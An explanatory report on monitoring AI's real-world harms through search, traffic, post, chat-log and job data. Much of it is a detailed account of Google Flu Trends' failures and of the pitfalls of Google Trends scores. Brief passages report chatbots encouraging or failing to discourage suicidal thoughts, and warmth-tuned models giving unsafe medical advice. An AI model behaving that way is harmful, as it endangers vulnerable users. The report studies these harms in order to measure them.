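# Tracking the real-world effects of AI with search, app and platform data

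## What are digital traces, and why use them to watch for harm from AI?

Digital trace data are the records people leave as a by-product of using digital services. A search engine stores the queries people type, a website logs its visits, and a forum keeps every post with its date. Howison, Wiggins and Crowston (2011), in *Validity Issues in the Use of Social Network Analysis*, describe these as found data, which nobody produced for research, and add that they record single events, whereas surveys record people's own summaries. Researchers can use a survey to ask a woman whether she relies on a chatbot for comfort, but if a trace shows that somebody opened the chatbot at two in the morning on eleven nights this month, they have to work out what that means.

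Researchers and public bodies have begun to search such records for signs of harm from widely used AI systems. They look for harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots, AI-generated misinformation and loss of work. Six kinds of trace matter most for this purpose.

Search data are counts of queries, such as the number of people in a country who typed "addicted to chatbot" in a given week. Web and app traffic data are counts of visits. In *How people are using GenAI chatbots*, the OECD, an intergovernmental body for economic policy, used the number of separate visitors to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to estimate chatbot use. It estimated that chatbot users grew from 36% to 63% of Singapore's population during 2025. Microsoft makes a comparable estimate from telemetry, the technical signals that devices send back to a software maker, and adjusts it for differences in device market share, internet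 access and population (Our World in Data, 2026).

Public posts are a third kind. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues took 5.7 million posts from the discussion site Reddit, dated January 2025 to June 2026, and used a language model to pick out about 575,000 that concerned harm from AI. Chat logs record people's conversations with chatbots. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI collected WildChat, the public dataset behind *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026), by offering two free chatbots on a public website from April 2023 and warning users that their conversations might be published. Job platforms hold dated adverts and career profiles, which researchers can use to count, for example, monthly openings for junior programmers. Code repositories, the online archives where programmers store and share their work, show who changed which program and when.

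### Why monitor AI after its release?

Developers usually test an AI system before they release it, but in controlled settings. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), points out that such tests leave out most of the variety of real use, and that the same system can answer the same request differently on different occasions. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which language models tuned to sound warm made errors 10 to 30 percentage points more often, including unsafe medical advice, yet scored about as well on standard tests as more reliable models did. The report also describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments, which may entrench a useless rule if they act early but may leave people exposed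 to harm if they wait for proof.

Some of this monitoring is now a legal duty. The EU AI Act requires monitoring and serious-incident reports for "high-risk" systems after they reach the market (*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, 2026), and NIST's risk framework also calls for continuous monitoring. But Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) found in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that the EU rules prescribe no method for analysing the data, and that nobody has a mandate to publish the incident reports. Outside the EU, as of May 2026, only California and (from 2027) New York required AI-specific reports, and only from a few leading developers about extreme events.

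The US Food and Drug Administration tracks a drug's effects across the population, links them to the observations of individual doctors, and can then add a warning or withdraw the drug. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) proposes similar monitoring for AI, which would link information about where firms build AI into their products, how people use those products, and what happens to people afterwards. The paper argues that governments currently have very little information about any of the three.

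Digital traces are attractive partly because the alternatives are slow. Official statistics on employment or health take weeks or months to appear. Surveys can only ask about an event after it has happened, and fewer people now answer them. Trials give the clearest evidence of cause, but *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) notes that participants drop out and may chat differently if they know researchers are reading their chats. The trials it describes mostly last three or four weeks, but a habit may take a year to form. The richest records, the full logs of the large chatbots, belong to the companies that run them.

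Catalogues of AI incidents fill part of the gap, but they draw mostly on news reports and work case by case. The MIT AI Incident Tracker's *Harm Taxonomy*, which rates the severity of each incident, warns that its method misses harms that build up across many events, such as the displacement of workers. A fall in job adverts could at least indicate that kind of harm.

Traces, by contrast, can arrive within days, cover millions of people and cost little. They also record what people did when no researcher was asking. *TED-On* (Sen, Flöck and colleagues, 2019), a guide to the errors in such data, describes this as both the advantage and the danger, because researchers observe behaviour directly but had no control over what prompted it and can easily misread it. A platform may also close its data to outsiders.

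### Use, exposure, harm and cause

Much confusion about AI's effects comes from failing to distinguish use of AI, exposure to its output, harm, and harm caused by AI. Suppose someone uses a chatbot to write a false story about a vaccine. Forty thousand people scroll past the story and are exposed to AI output, though most don't know where it came from. Some readers believe it, skip the vaccination and fall ill, which is harm. But a few of those readers had already decided against the vaccine, so the harm caused by AI includes only the illnesses that would not have happened without the story.

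People drop out at each step, so we can infer little about the next step from a large number at one step. The terms also change meaning between fields. In labour economics, an occupation's "AI exposure score" is an estimate of how much of its work AI could do or speed up, whether or not anyone in the occupation uses AI.

The six kinds of trace differ a good deal in how far along this chain they go.

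| Trace | Use of AI | Exposure to AI output | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search queries | Partly, through searches for AI products | Hardly at all | Indirectly, through searches for symptoms or help |
| Web and app traffic | Yes, as visits and time spent | Partly, as visits to sites that carry AI-made material | No |
| Public posts | Only where people mention it | Yes, if someone can identify the AI-made posts | Partly, as people's own accounts |
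| Chat logs | Yes, in detail | Yes, for the person chatting | Partly, as signs of distress in the text |
| Job platforms | Rarely, as adverts that ask for AI skills | Hardly at all | Partly, as fewer openings or hires |
| Code repositories | Partly, where programmers label AI's contributions | Partly, where others adopt AI-written code | Indirectly, as faults or fewer newcomers |

None of the six shows by itself that AI caused a harm. That requires a comparison with what would have happened without the AI, for instance between people who lost access to a chatbot during an outage and similar people who did not. Even chat logs, which come closest to the harmed person, can't replace this comparison. Bengio and colleagues cite figures suggesting that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 490,000 people, show signs of an acute mental health crisis such as psychosis or mania. This establishes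 that many people in crisis use ChatGPT, but not whether the crisis began before the first conversation or whether the conversations made it better or worse.

### What a count of traces contains

Counting traces is easy. The hard part is getting from the count back to the number of people affected. A simple formula shows why:

traces = capture rate × real events + traces with other causes

The capture rate is the share of real events that leave a trace in the monitored data. If 1,000 people in a country are dependent on a chatbot in a given month, and 2% of them post about it, that makes 20 posts. If another 10 posts use the same words for unrelated reasons, perhaps as jokes or in adverts for a therapy app, the monitor counts 30 posts.

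The next month newspapers run a series on chatbot dependence. People who had kept quiet now recognise their own situation and write about it, so the capture rate doubles to 4%. The count becomes 40 + 10 = 50, a rise of two-thirds, with no new case. A monitor who still believed in the 2% rate would subtract the 10 unrelated posts, divide 40 by 0.02 and announce 2,000 cases. The error can also run the other way. Had the number of cases halved to 500 while the capture rate doubled, the count would have stayed at 30 and the improvement would have gone unnoticed. (News coverage would probably bring in more jokes and adverts as well; the example holds them at 10 for simplicity.)

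The Reddit study gives a sense of how large the last term can be. Rowe and colleagues hand-checked their classifier, the program that sorts posts into "AI harm" and "not AI harm", on 100 posts. About 30% of the posts it had flagged were not about AI harm. If that share held throughout, about 170,000 of the 575,000 posts would be traces with other causes. The researchers had deliberately set the filter loosely to miss little, and relied on later steps to remove the noise. In the same check, the classifier found 97% of the posts that did concern AI harm. The capture rate could still be lower, because it is a share of harmed people, most of whom may never write on Reddit. The site's users are younger, more educated, and more often male and American than the general public. Rowe and colleagues therefore treat the posts as partial and noisy traces that are useful as an early warning.

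Mengesha and colleagues reach a similar formula from epidemiology. A raw count of incidents depends on how readily people report them, how much the product is used, and the harm per use. The last two multiply to give the "real events" above, so even a perfect count of harm would rise if a product merely gained users. In their example, chatbots and self-harm in the United States, they found 8 matching records for 2024 and 77 for 2025 in the OECD's news-based incident monitor, but most of the increase was repetition. After they removed duplicates and general articles, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

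They then estimated the number of conversations from company figures and web traffic. Conversations in which US users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm rose from about 4 million to 12 million between the two years. Those in which the chatbot encouraged such thoughts, or failed to discourage them, rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. The number of bad responses therefore grew by a factor of about 1.7 while their share fell from 60% to 33%, so newspapers could write opposite headlines from the same estimates.

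The estimates are rough. They extend OpenAI's figures to every other chatbot. They also take the rate of bad responses from OpenAI's tests on deliberately difficult conversations, which probably makes the totals too high. Mengesha and colleagues give only a 59% probability to the interpretation that use grew while harm per use fell. They also count a bad response as the harm, although the injury that matters is whatever the person did next.

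### Checking a trace against the world

Ground truth, an independent and trusted measurement of the same thing, resolves the formula's ambiguity. Doctors' reports provide it for influenza, and payroll counts provide it for employment. In the example above, clinic records showing 1,000 cases in both months would have shown that the capture rate had changed, not the number of cases.

Ground truth often comes late, which is the usual reason for nowcasting, or estimating the present value of something before its official figure arrives. The best-known attempt is Google Flu Trends, which estimated current influenza from search queries. Official figures for flu and employment come out within a few months, so forecasters learn how wrong their estimates were. Dependence on chatbots has no official figure, so a monitor can publish estimates of it for years without that correction. Even for the narrower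 question of whether a released AI system gives right answers, researchers whom Rao and colleagues quote describe ground truth as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable".

A trace can also match the records perfectly and still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the extent to which a measure captures what it is supposed to capture. Hours spent with a chatbot are a poor measure of dependence if they don't distinguish a novelist who drafts with it all day from a man who cannot sleep without talking to it. Howison and colleagues warn especially about the labels that platforms attach to their own data. A "friend" on a social network, for example, may not be a friend in the ordinary sense. Language models can now score thousands of conversations for loneliness or attachment, which makes the problem easier to overlook. Mitchell and colleagues consider such scores weak approximations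 that hold only in the setting where they were built, unless they are properly validated against people's actual states.

Finally, even when ground truth confirms that a measure is sound, a confounder may still mislead. A confounder is a third factor that is correlated with both AI use and the outcome, and so makes AI use look like the cause of the outcome. Bengio and colleagues found no clear evidence that chatbots cause any particular mental health condition, but they cite studies in which people with existing vulnerabilities used AI more heavily. Those people are also more likely to have a crisis later, with or without a chatbot. Heavy users would therefore have more crises than light users even if chatbots had no effect, and counting the crises more accurately would not remove the difference.

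## Why did Google Flu Trends fail?

Google launched Flu Trends as a free public service in November 2008 and later extended it to more than two dozen countries. It closed the service in August 2015, according to *Evaluating Google, Twitter, and Wikipedia as Tools for Influenza Surveillance*. Researchers know its errors in unusual detail because anyone could check each estimate against doctors' reports a week or two later.

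### How Google built it

In the United States those reports come from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Clinics across the country tell the CDC what share of their patients have an influenza-like illness, meaning a fever with a cough or sore throat. The CDC needs one to two weeks to collect and publish the figures. Google wanted to estimate the same share within about a day.

Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues, in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data* (2009), explained the method. They took the 50 million most common search queries in the country and counted each one week by week. They then divided each count by all the searches made in that place and week, so that the general growth of Google would not look like an epidemic. Next they compared every query, on its own, with the CDC's figures for nine regions over 128 weeks, which made 9 × 128 = 1,152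 data points. This took 450 million fitted models. They ranked the queries by how well they matched, added them together from the top down, and found that the sum of the best 45 gave the most accurate estimates for weeks held back from the fitting. The final model had one input:

logit(I) = α × logit(Q) + error

Here, I is the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness and Q is the share of searches that use one of the 45 queries. The logit of a share p is ln(p / (1 − p)), and using it keeps the estimate between 0 and 100%. Google estimated a single multiplier, α, from the data for 2003 to 2007 and applied it to every region.

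Over 42 later weeks that were not used to fit the model, the estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures. Ginsberg and colleagues were more cautious than much of the publicity that followed. They wrote that the system should not replace ordinary surveillance, and that during a pandemic, healthy but worried people might search for flu and push the estimates too high.

### The failures

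In the spring of 2009, months after Google Flu Trends launched, a new H1N1 virus ("swine flu") spread through the United States. It was the first pandemic since the launch, and Google's estimates were far too low. *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) compared how much illness Google and the official data showed above the normal level for the season. Google's total excess for the national spring wave was about a thirtieth of the official figure. In New York City, flu-like illness reached 14.3% of emergency department visits, while Google's estimate for New York State peaked at 1.4%.

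In September 2009, Google introduced a revised model that used about 160 search queries. It tracked that autumn's flu wave well at the national level. But from 21 August 2011 to 1 September 2013, its estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks. In the worst week, that of 13 January 2013, Google estimated that flu-like illness accounted for 10.56% of doctor visits, while the CDC reported 4.52%, according to Google's own account in *Google Disease Trends* (Copeland, Romano and colleagues, 2013).

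Correlations hid much of this. A correlation measures whether two series rise and fall together, so a model that always gives double the true figure scores a perfect 1. Olson and colleagues found that Google's estimates explained 90% of the week-to-week variation in the official figures during the 2012–13 season, although they overstated the epidemic's size by a factor of 2.7. Correlations also depend on which weeks are included. For the spring wave of 2009, Olson and colleagues calculated that the original model explained 91% of the variation, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.95. *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011), by researchers at Google and the CDC, used slightly different dates, left out two weeks of intense news coverage, and reported a correlation of 0.29. It still concluded that both models had performed well over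 the pandemic as a whole.

### Chance matches among 50 million queries

Some unrelated queries will match any short series, if there are enough queries to choose from. The 1,152 data points sound like plenty, but they are far from independent. Flu this week resembles flu last week, and the nine regions have their epidemics at roughly the same time. Suppose, for illustration, that the points carry as much information as 20 independent observations. The standard test for a correlation r among n observations is

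t = r × √(n − 2) / √(1 − r²)

With r = 0.7 and n = 20, t is about 4.16. An unrelated series has a probability of about 0.0003 of reaching that value, so 50 million unrelated queries would produce about 50,000,000 × 0.0003 = 15,000 false matches. A stricter cut-off of 0.9 would leave only one or two. If all 1,152 points had been independent, the best of 50 million unrelated queries would typically have reached a correlation of only about 0.16. The risk of false matches comes from having few independent observations for so many candidates, and a larger volume of searches would not reduce it. Google's requirement that a query fit all nine regions did help, because a query is much less likely to fit nine regions by chance than one.

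"High school basketball" ranked in the top 100 of the 50 million queries for correlation with flu, because American schools play basketball in winter, when flu also peaks. The correlation returns every year because the season is a confounder that affects both series, so it isn't an accident of sampling. Testing the model on another year doesn't expose the problem, because the held-back 2007–08 season followed the same winter pattern.

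The final model used the 45 top-ranked queries. Basketball was among the next 55, of which 19 had nothing to do with flu. Accuracy dropped steeply once the sum included the 81st query, "oscar nominations". Ginsberg and colleagues describe the cut at 45 as automatic, while *The Parable of Google Flu* (2014), a critique by David Lazer and three colleagues, describes it as an ad hoc removal of odd terms. On either account, the high rank of such terms was a warning that the screening method favored queries that were most common in winter.

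The 45 surviving queries all looked medical, but many were still tied to the season. *The Parable of Google Flu* calls the original model "part flu detector, part winter detector". Cook and colleagues found that 42% of the queries' search volume concerned complications of flu, such as pneumonia and bronchitis. During the 2009 pandemic, searches for "symptoms of flu" kept pace with doctors' reports, while searches for "symptoms of bronchitis" and "symptoms of pneumonia" fell well short. The virus had arrived in spring, and people who caught it seem to have searched differently.

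The revision dealt with this by using more queries that mentioned flu directly. In the new model, 72% of the queries contained the word "flu", up from 14%. This may have introduced a different weakness, since people also search for "flu" when they have only read about it.

### Changes by the company and manipulation by users

*The Parable of Google Flu* attributes the errors partly to "big data hubris", the assumption that a very large dataset can replace traditional measurement rather than supplement it. It also attributes them to changes in Google's search engine. Google's official blog reported 86 changes to search in June and July 2012 alone.

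Two earlier changes matter most. In June 2011 Google announced that it was suggesting related searches to users, and in February 2012 that it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as "fever" and "cough". After these changes, someone with a cold who typed "cough" might see flu among the results and search for how to tell the two apart. In the previous section's formula, the capture rate and the traces with other causes both go up, while the number of people with flu stays the same. The critics found that searches about flu treatments, and about the difference between a cold and flu, closely followed Google's errors. This fits their explanation, but the evidence is circumstantial. Google never published the list of searches it used, so the critics had to reconstruct it with Google Correlate, a public tool that returned the queries that had moved most like any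 given series of figures.

The critique distinguishes such changes by the company from deliberate manipulation of the data by users. Political campaigns and firms, for example, have tried to push their candidate or product up Twitter's list of trending topics because they knew journalists were watching it. The critics saw no sign of manipulation in Google Flu Trends. The distinction still matters for a monitoring system, because manipulation becomes more tempting as more people rely on the results, while a company usually changes its service for unrelated reasons.

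### Did news coverage cause the error?

Copeland and colleagues at Google instead attributed the 2012–13 overestimate to healthy people who searched because of alarming news. The season was early and fairly severe, and New York State declared a public health emergency in January. Google already had "spike detectors" to remove sudden jumps in a query, but they were designed for news stories, which normally last three to seven days, and this time the searches stayed high all season. The mechanism is credible, since Broniatowski, Paul and Dredze (2013) report in *National and Local Influenza Surveillance through Twitter* that media attention adds "chatter" about flu by people who don't have it, which makes social media estimates less accurate.

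News coverage does not explain the previous winter's errors, however. In the first week of 2012, during a mild season, Google's estimate was 2.86% and the CDC's figure was 1.74%. Google was off by only 1.1 percentage points, but that made its estimate about 65% too high. *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) points out that Google judged its errors in percentage points, which makes those of a mild season look small. The paper also notes that the revised model had performed well during the swine flu coverage of 2009, and that Google's chart of news coverage against errors appears to contain no news data before 2010.

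Google's own recalculations suggest that flaws in the model also contributed to the error. Copeland and colleagues retrained it on data up to 2012, and the estimate for the worst week fell from 10.56% to 8.21%. ElasticNet, which gives each query its own weight and shrinks the weights of unhelpful ones, lowered it to 5.82%, removing more than three-quarters of the original overestimate. The news coverage was the same in all three calculations. So even if alarmed readers started the surge in searches, a better model would have avoided most of the overestimate.

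News coverage probably explains much of the jump in January 2013. The long run of overestimates that began in 2011 must have had another cause as well. Changes to the search engine are a plausible one, but nobody outside Google could properly test this.

### The comparison with a simple baseline

A more basic question is whether the searches told health officials anything they could not have worked out already. Flu changes fairly slowly, so the CDC's last published figure, adjusted for the time of year, is already a good estimate of the present. *The Parable of Google Flu* compared three methods on weeks that had played no part in fitting them, and measured the average size of the error in percentage points of doctor visits:

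- 0.486 for Google's estimate
- 0.311 for the CDC's figures from two or more weeks earlier, with an adjustment for the week of the year
- 0.232 for the two combined

The share of the baseline's error that a new method removes is 1 − (error of the method / error of the baseline). For Google Flu Trends alone, this is 1 − 0.486/0.311, or −56%, so officials would have done better to extend the old figures instead. For the combination, it is 1 − 0.232/0.311, or about 25%. The searches contained useful information about flu, but far less than the headline correlations had implied.

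The combination worked partly because Google's errors were persistent. If the estimate for two weeks ago was two points too high, this week's was probably too high as well, so the combined model lowered it accordingly. *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends* (Kandula and Shaman, 2019) later made a similar correction, using official and Google figures from the previous three weeks. It cut the mean squared error by 44% over five seasons and by 80% in 2012–13.

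In 2013, Google changed the model to give searches less weight during heavy news coverage. In the following season, its estimates were still too high in 23 of 31 weeks, and the estimated peak was about 30% above the CDC's. Lazer and colleagues put the average error at 0.211, against 0.233 for a baseline model that used older CDC figures and the time of year, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Combining Google's estimates with the baseline's data reduced the error to 0.085. The researchers also warned that the change might hide a real epidemic, since newspapers write most about flu during one.

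### Models that recalibrate every week

In *What Can Digital Disease Detection Learn from (an External Revision to) Google Flu Trends*, Santillana, Zhang and colleagues (2014) rebuilt the system so that it corrected itself. They started with the 100 queries that Google Correlate matched most closely to the CDC's figures, including "harlem globetrotters" (an exhibition basketball team) and "st louis cardinals spring training". They kept all the queries but gave each a separate weight, which they recalculated every week as new CDC figures came out. Most of the sporting terms ended up with little or no weight. In 2012–13 the rebuilt system's typical error was 0.9 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for Google's, even though Google's estimates correlated slightly better with the CDC's figures (0.927 against 0.919).

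ARGO, short for "AutoRegression with GOogle search data", added the history of flu itself. Yang, Santillana and Kou (2015), in *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO*, estimated the present level as

current flu = constant + weighted sum of the past 52 weekly CDC figures + weighted sum of 100 search queries + error

ARGO first transforms the flu figures with the logit and the search volumes with a logarithm. Every week it recalculates all the weights from the latest 104 weeks of data, so search habits from more than two years ago no longer affect them. Because there are more weights to estimate than weeks of data, ordinary regression would fail. ARGO therefore adds a penalty for every weight that differs from zero, and a query keeps its weight only if it improves the fit by more than the penalty. On average, 14 of the 100 queries had nonzero weights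 in a given week.

Yang and colleagues tested the method on past data from March 2009 to July 2015. The table shows each method's root-mean-square error, which weights large misses heavily, divided by the error from repeating last week's CDC figure. A value above 1 means the method did worse than repeating that figure.

| Method | Whole period | H1N1 outbreak, 2009 | 2012–13 season |
|---|---|---|---|
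| Google Flu Trends | 2.22 | 0.77 | 4.45 |
| CDC figures for the past three weeks | 0.96 | 0.81 | 1.19 |
| Google Flu Trends plus those CDC figures | 0.91 | 0.58 | 1.28 |
| Method of Santillana and colleagues | 0.92 | 0.83 | 1.09 |
| ARGO | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.69 |

ARGO was the only method that clearly beat the repeated figure in 2012–13. When H1N1 arrived out of season, ARGO's first estimate was too low because it gave weight to past flu. The next week's estimate corrected the error by relying more on searches. ARGO missed the 2012–13 peak by a week, compared with about four weeks for Google. Yang and colleagues warn that any abrupt change to the search engine would still affect ARGO's accuracy.

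Later versions track flu in smaller areas. *Accurate regional influenza epidemics tracking using Internet search data* (Ning, Yang and Kou, 2019) reports 30% less error across US regions than the best alternative tested. *Improved state-level influenza nowcasting in the United States* compares its model with a baseline built from the previous 52 weeks of official figures. The model also uses those figures, so any gain over the baseline must come from the newer data, which are searches and electronic health records.

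### How defenders of online data replied

Some defenders thought the critics were judging a whole field by one badly maintained product. Santillana and colleagues wrote that "a methodological problem has a methodological solution", and their results support them. *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches* found that adding even Google's flawed estimates to a constantly updated model based on past flu levels reduced the error by 16% to 53%, depending on how much past data the model used. Paul, Dredze and Broniatowski, in *Twitter improves influenza forecasting* (2014), reported that adding Twitter data to past flu figures reduced the error by 17% to 30%.

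When the Twitter researchers made their case in *Science*, Lazer and his co-authors agreed, in their *Response* (2014), that not all such projects shared the faults of Google Flu Trends. But they gave reasons for caution about Twitter. Its users and their habits had changed markedly within a few years, the company kept adjusting what counted as "trending", and networks of bots would post whatever a customer paid for. The *Response* also cited a study in which seemingly irrelevant tweets, such as those about zombies, were moderately good indicators of flu.

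By then the two sides disagreed less about flu than about how well the successful methods would work for other subjects. Every method that worked could be adjusted each week using a new official figure.

### Tests for later monitors

Any monitor built on digital traces should have to beat a simple baseline on data that its builders have not used. For flu, the baseline is last week's figure or the usual level for the season. For junior programmer job adverts, it might be last month's number, adjusted for the time of year. The test also has to use the figures that were available when each forecast would have been made. The CDC revises its flu figures for weeks after first publishing them, and Paul and his co-authors objected that earlier studies had used the final versions. Yang and colleagues repeated their test with the unrevised figures and found ARGO's accuracy essentially unchanged.

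A monitor also needs regular recalibration, and someone has to be responsible for it. In 2011 Cook and colleagues wrote that Google would update its models every year. Two years later Copeland and colleagues explained that Google had not updated the U.S. model because the 2009 version had seemed to perform well. Where there is no official figure to recalibrate against, as with dependence on chatbots, the builders would have to pay for a substitute, such as a repeated survey or clinical interviews with a sample of users.

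Finally, outsiders need access to the inputs. Lazer and colleagues found that a file Google had labelled as the 2009 model's estimates for past years actually held the 2008 model's estimates, and they could prove it only because the Internet Archive had kept an old copy of the website. Google had a reason to keep its queries secret. When the *New York Times* printed one of them in 2008, searches for it rose at once. But the secrecy also prevented outsiders from checking which queries had gone wrong in 2012. A monitor's operators could publish its list of queries after a delay, or show it to independent auditors from the start. Neither would reveal anything about individual users, because the data are weekly totals.

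## Can search data show that AI is harming people?

Flu Trends is gone, but Google still publishes search data through Google Trends, a free website with figures going back to 2004. Anyone can enter a phrase such as "ChatGPT addiction" and get a chart of how searches for it have changed. The line on the chart can rise for reasons unrelated to anyone's health, such as a fall in the number of other searches, so a rise is not by itself evidence of a growing problem.

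### How Google Trends calculates its scores

Google Trends does not give counts of searches. On its help page, Google explains that it takes a sample of searches and divides the number for a given term by all searches made in the same place and period. It then rescales the results so that the highest point on the chart is 100:

score in week t = 100 × (n_t / N_t) / (highest value of n / N in the chosen period)

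n_t is the number of sampled searches for the term in week t, and N_t is the total number of sampled searches that week. Google rounds the score to a whole number.

In a guide for psychologists, Moon and Barlev (2026) call the tool's scores "proportions of proportions". They are easy to misread. Suppose a term accounts for 200 of 1 million searches in the first week (0.02%) and 240 of 1.5 million in the second (0.016%). Searches for the term have risen by a fifth, but its score has dropped from 100 to 80. In the third week, a news story brings 2,000 searches out of 1 million (0.2%). That week now scores 100, and if someone downloads the chart again, the first two weeks will have fallen to 10 and 8.

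Search data is also harder to interpret for rare terms. To protect privacy, Google shows a 0 when too few people searched for a term, and it doesn't disclose the threshold. A 0 therefore means the figure is missing, and the true number may be well above zero. Google also adds random noise to the scores and warns that a spike in a rarely used term may be only noise. A copy of Google's help page from April 2026 lacks this warning, so either the noise or its disclosure is recent.

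### How much the scores change between downloads

Google draws a new sample every day, so two researchers who request the same chart on different days get different numbers. Moon and Barlev requested the same charts on six days and calculated how well the results agreed, from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement). Charts with no zeros averaged 0.95. Those with up to 10% zeros averaged 0.73, and those with more than 50% averaged 0.06, which makes them useless. Agreement was better for the broad topic "Sadness" than for the phrase "I'm sad", for large populations than for small ones, and for weekly figures than for daily ones.

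*The (mis)use of Google Trends data in the social sciences* (Hölzl, Keusch and Sajons, 2025) reviewed 360 studies published up to 2021. In the large majority, researchers did not test whether their search terms measured what they were supposed to measure, or consider whether another sample of Google's data would have given the same result. Hölzl and colleagues emailed Google to ask how it draws the samples, but got no reply.

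Two groups have since repeated published analyses on new samples. In *Evaluating single-sample Google Trends research studies*, Raubenheimer, Buckley and colleagues (2023) re-ran four studies on 130 samples each. One was a 2014 paper by Lazer and colleagues, the critics of Google Flu Trends. All four results varied across samples, some slightly and some enough to change the outcome.

In the larger test, *When Samples Shape Significance* (2026), Ale, Islam and colleagues found 73 papers in leading economics journals that used Google Trends, and could reconstruct the data for 24 of them. They downloaded the search data for each of those 24 papers again on 40 different days and repeated the paper's calculations each time, changing nothing else. The 24 papers contained 91 estimates, so this produced 3,640 new results.

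Originally, 85% of the estimates were statistically significant at the usual 5% level, compared with 55% in the new samples. The t-statistic, which is an estimate divided by its standard error, shrank by 31% on average. About 9% of the new results pointed in the opposite direction from the original, and more than half of those were statistically significant. However, 11 of the 24 papers kept their significant results in all 40 samples.

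Of the new t-statistics, 70% were smaller than the published ones. About half would have been smaller if the published results had come from typical samples. Ale and colleagues explain the difference by selection. Lucky samples produce stronger results, and stronger results are more likely to be published, even if nobody cheats. This explanation assumes that Google still produces its scores as it did when the original researchers downloaded them, in some cases years earlier. If Google has added noise since then, part of the lost significance comes from that change.

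### What happens when people ask a chatbot instead

Every score is a share of all searches, so it depends on what else people are searching for. Suppose 1,000 searches a week concern some harm, and the harm stays constant while people move a fifth of all their searches to chatbots.

| | Searches about the harm | All searches | Share | Change in share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before chatbots | 1,000 | 10 million | 0.0100% | |
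| Only other searches move | 1,000 | 8 million | 0.0125% | +25% |
| All searches move equally | 800 | 8 million | 0.0100% | none |
| Half the searches about the harm move | 500 | 8 million | 0.00625% | −37.5% |

If a fraction r of the relevant searches and a fraction d of all searches disappear, the relevant searches' share of the total is multiplied by (1 − r) / (1 − d). A researcher who sees only this share cannot tell whether it changed because the harm changed or because r and d differ.

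Three groups have studied whether people search less once they start using chatbots. All three used records from Comscore, which tracks the desktop browsing of a panel of American households, and compared people who had started using chatbots with people who started later or had not yet started. *The Impact of LLM Adoption on Online User Behavior* (Padilla, Lam and colleagues, 2025) followed 2,041 households that began using chatbots in the first year after ChatGPT's release. Their searches declined gradually, and from about the 20th week were more than 20% below the earlier level.

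*Beyond Search* (Gholami, Firullo and colleagues, 2026) reached a different conclusion, suggesting that chatbots can complement search. Among 4,394 people who started using chatbots in late 2023 or January 2024, searches rose briefly and then drifted down, but the estimates were too noisy to show a lasting change. In a separate study that recorded the browsing of 308 people in 2025, most chatbot use happened in sessions that also included a search engine.

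The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because Gholami and colleagues reported only the first 12 weeks after adoption. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) found both patterns in the same 1,008 households. Searches rose in the week of adoption and the next three weeks, then fell. By weeks 20 to 30 they were down by about 39% of the earlier average.

None of this proves that chatbots caused the fall. People may take up a chatbot when they start a new project or look for a job, which would temporarily raise their searches anyway. Shi and colleagues also studied what happened after 5 February 2025, when OpenAI extended ChatGPT's web search to people without an account. Households that had been using ChatGPT without an account used it more afterwards, but their ordinary searches did not detectably change overall. Only those that had searched little beforehand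 cut back, by 3.71 searches a week, or about 36%. The causal evidence is therefore stronger for light searchers than for other households.

A rough calculation shows how much this could have distorted Google Trends by mid-2025. In Shi and colleagues' data, at most 7.9% of households visited ChatGPT in a month, while about 49% used a search engine. If all the ChatGPT households also used search engines, and searched as often as the others, they made about 16% of searches. A 39% cut in their searches would lower the total by about 6% and raise the score of an unaffected term by about 7%. That distortion would matter, but it is far smaller than the 25% in the table. The effect has probably grown since. Shi and colleagues say OpenAI reported in November 2026 that ChatGPT's search volume had reached a fifth of Google's, although some of those requests would never have gone to Google.

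The searches that could reveal harm may well move to chatbots faster than the average search. Padilla and colleagues found that questions and other searches for information declined, while searches for the name of a particular website did not. A worried person's question about symptoms is a search for information, and someone who depends on a chatbot for comfort is especially likely to ask the chatbot instead. The capture rate would then fall most among the people a monitor is trying to find.

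People also word their searches differently now. Rogers (2025), the data editor of Google Trends, writes in *Year in Search 2025* that questions have become more conversational since Google added AI features. Tech Newsday's *AI is reshaping how people look for information* reports that searches beginning "Tell me about" rose by 70% in 2025 and those beginning "How do I" by 25%. Someone who would once have typed "chatgpt addiction" may now type "how do I stop talking to ChatGPT every night", and a monitor that tracks the old phrase will miss the new one.

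Researchers can remove one of these distortions quite easily. If they request two terms on the same chart, Google puts both on the same scale, and dividing one score by the other cancels out the total number of searches:

(n_A / N) / (n_B / N) = n_A / n_B

The name of a well-known website would be a sensible second term, since searches for these names seem to have held steady. It needs to be about as popular as the first term, or the smaller score will round to zero. But no comparison term can recover the searches that have moved to chatbots.

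### Searches that no person made

Programs also search Google, and AI has given companies more reasons to run them. The best public figure comes from Google's lawsuit against SerpApi, a company that copies search results and sells them. Google accused SerpApi of sending hundreds of millions of automated requests a day and said the number had risen by "as much as 25,000%" over two years, according to IPWatchdog's *Google Sues SerpApi for ‘Parasitic’ Scraping and Circumvention of Protection Measures* (2025). This is Google's own estimate, and a court has since dismissed the case, according to Silktide's *serpapi vs google lawsuit*. The figure also covers all of SerpApi's customers, so it doesn't show how many requests came from AI agents.

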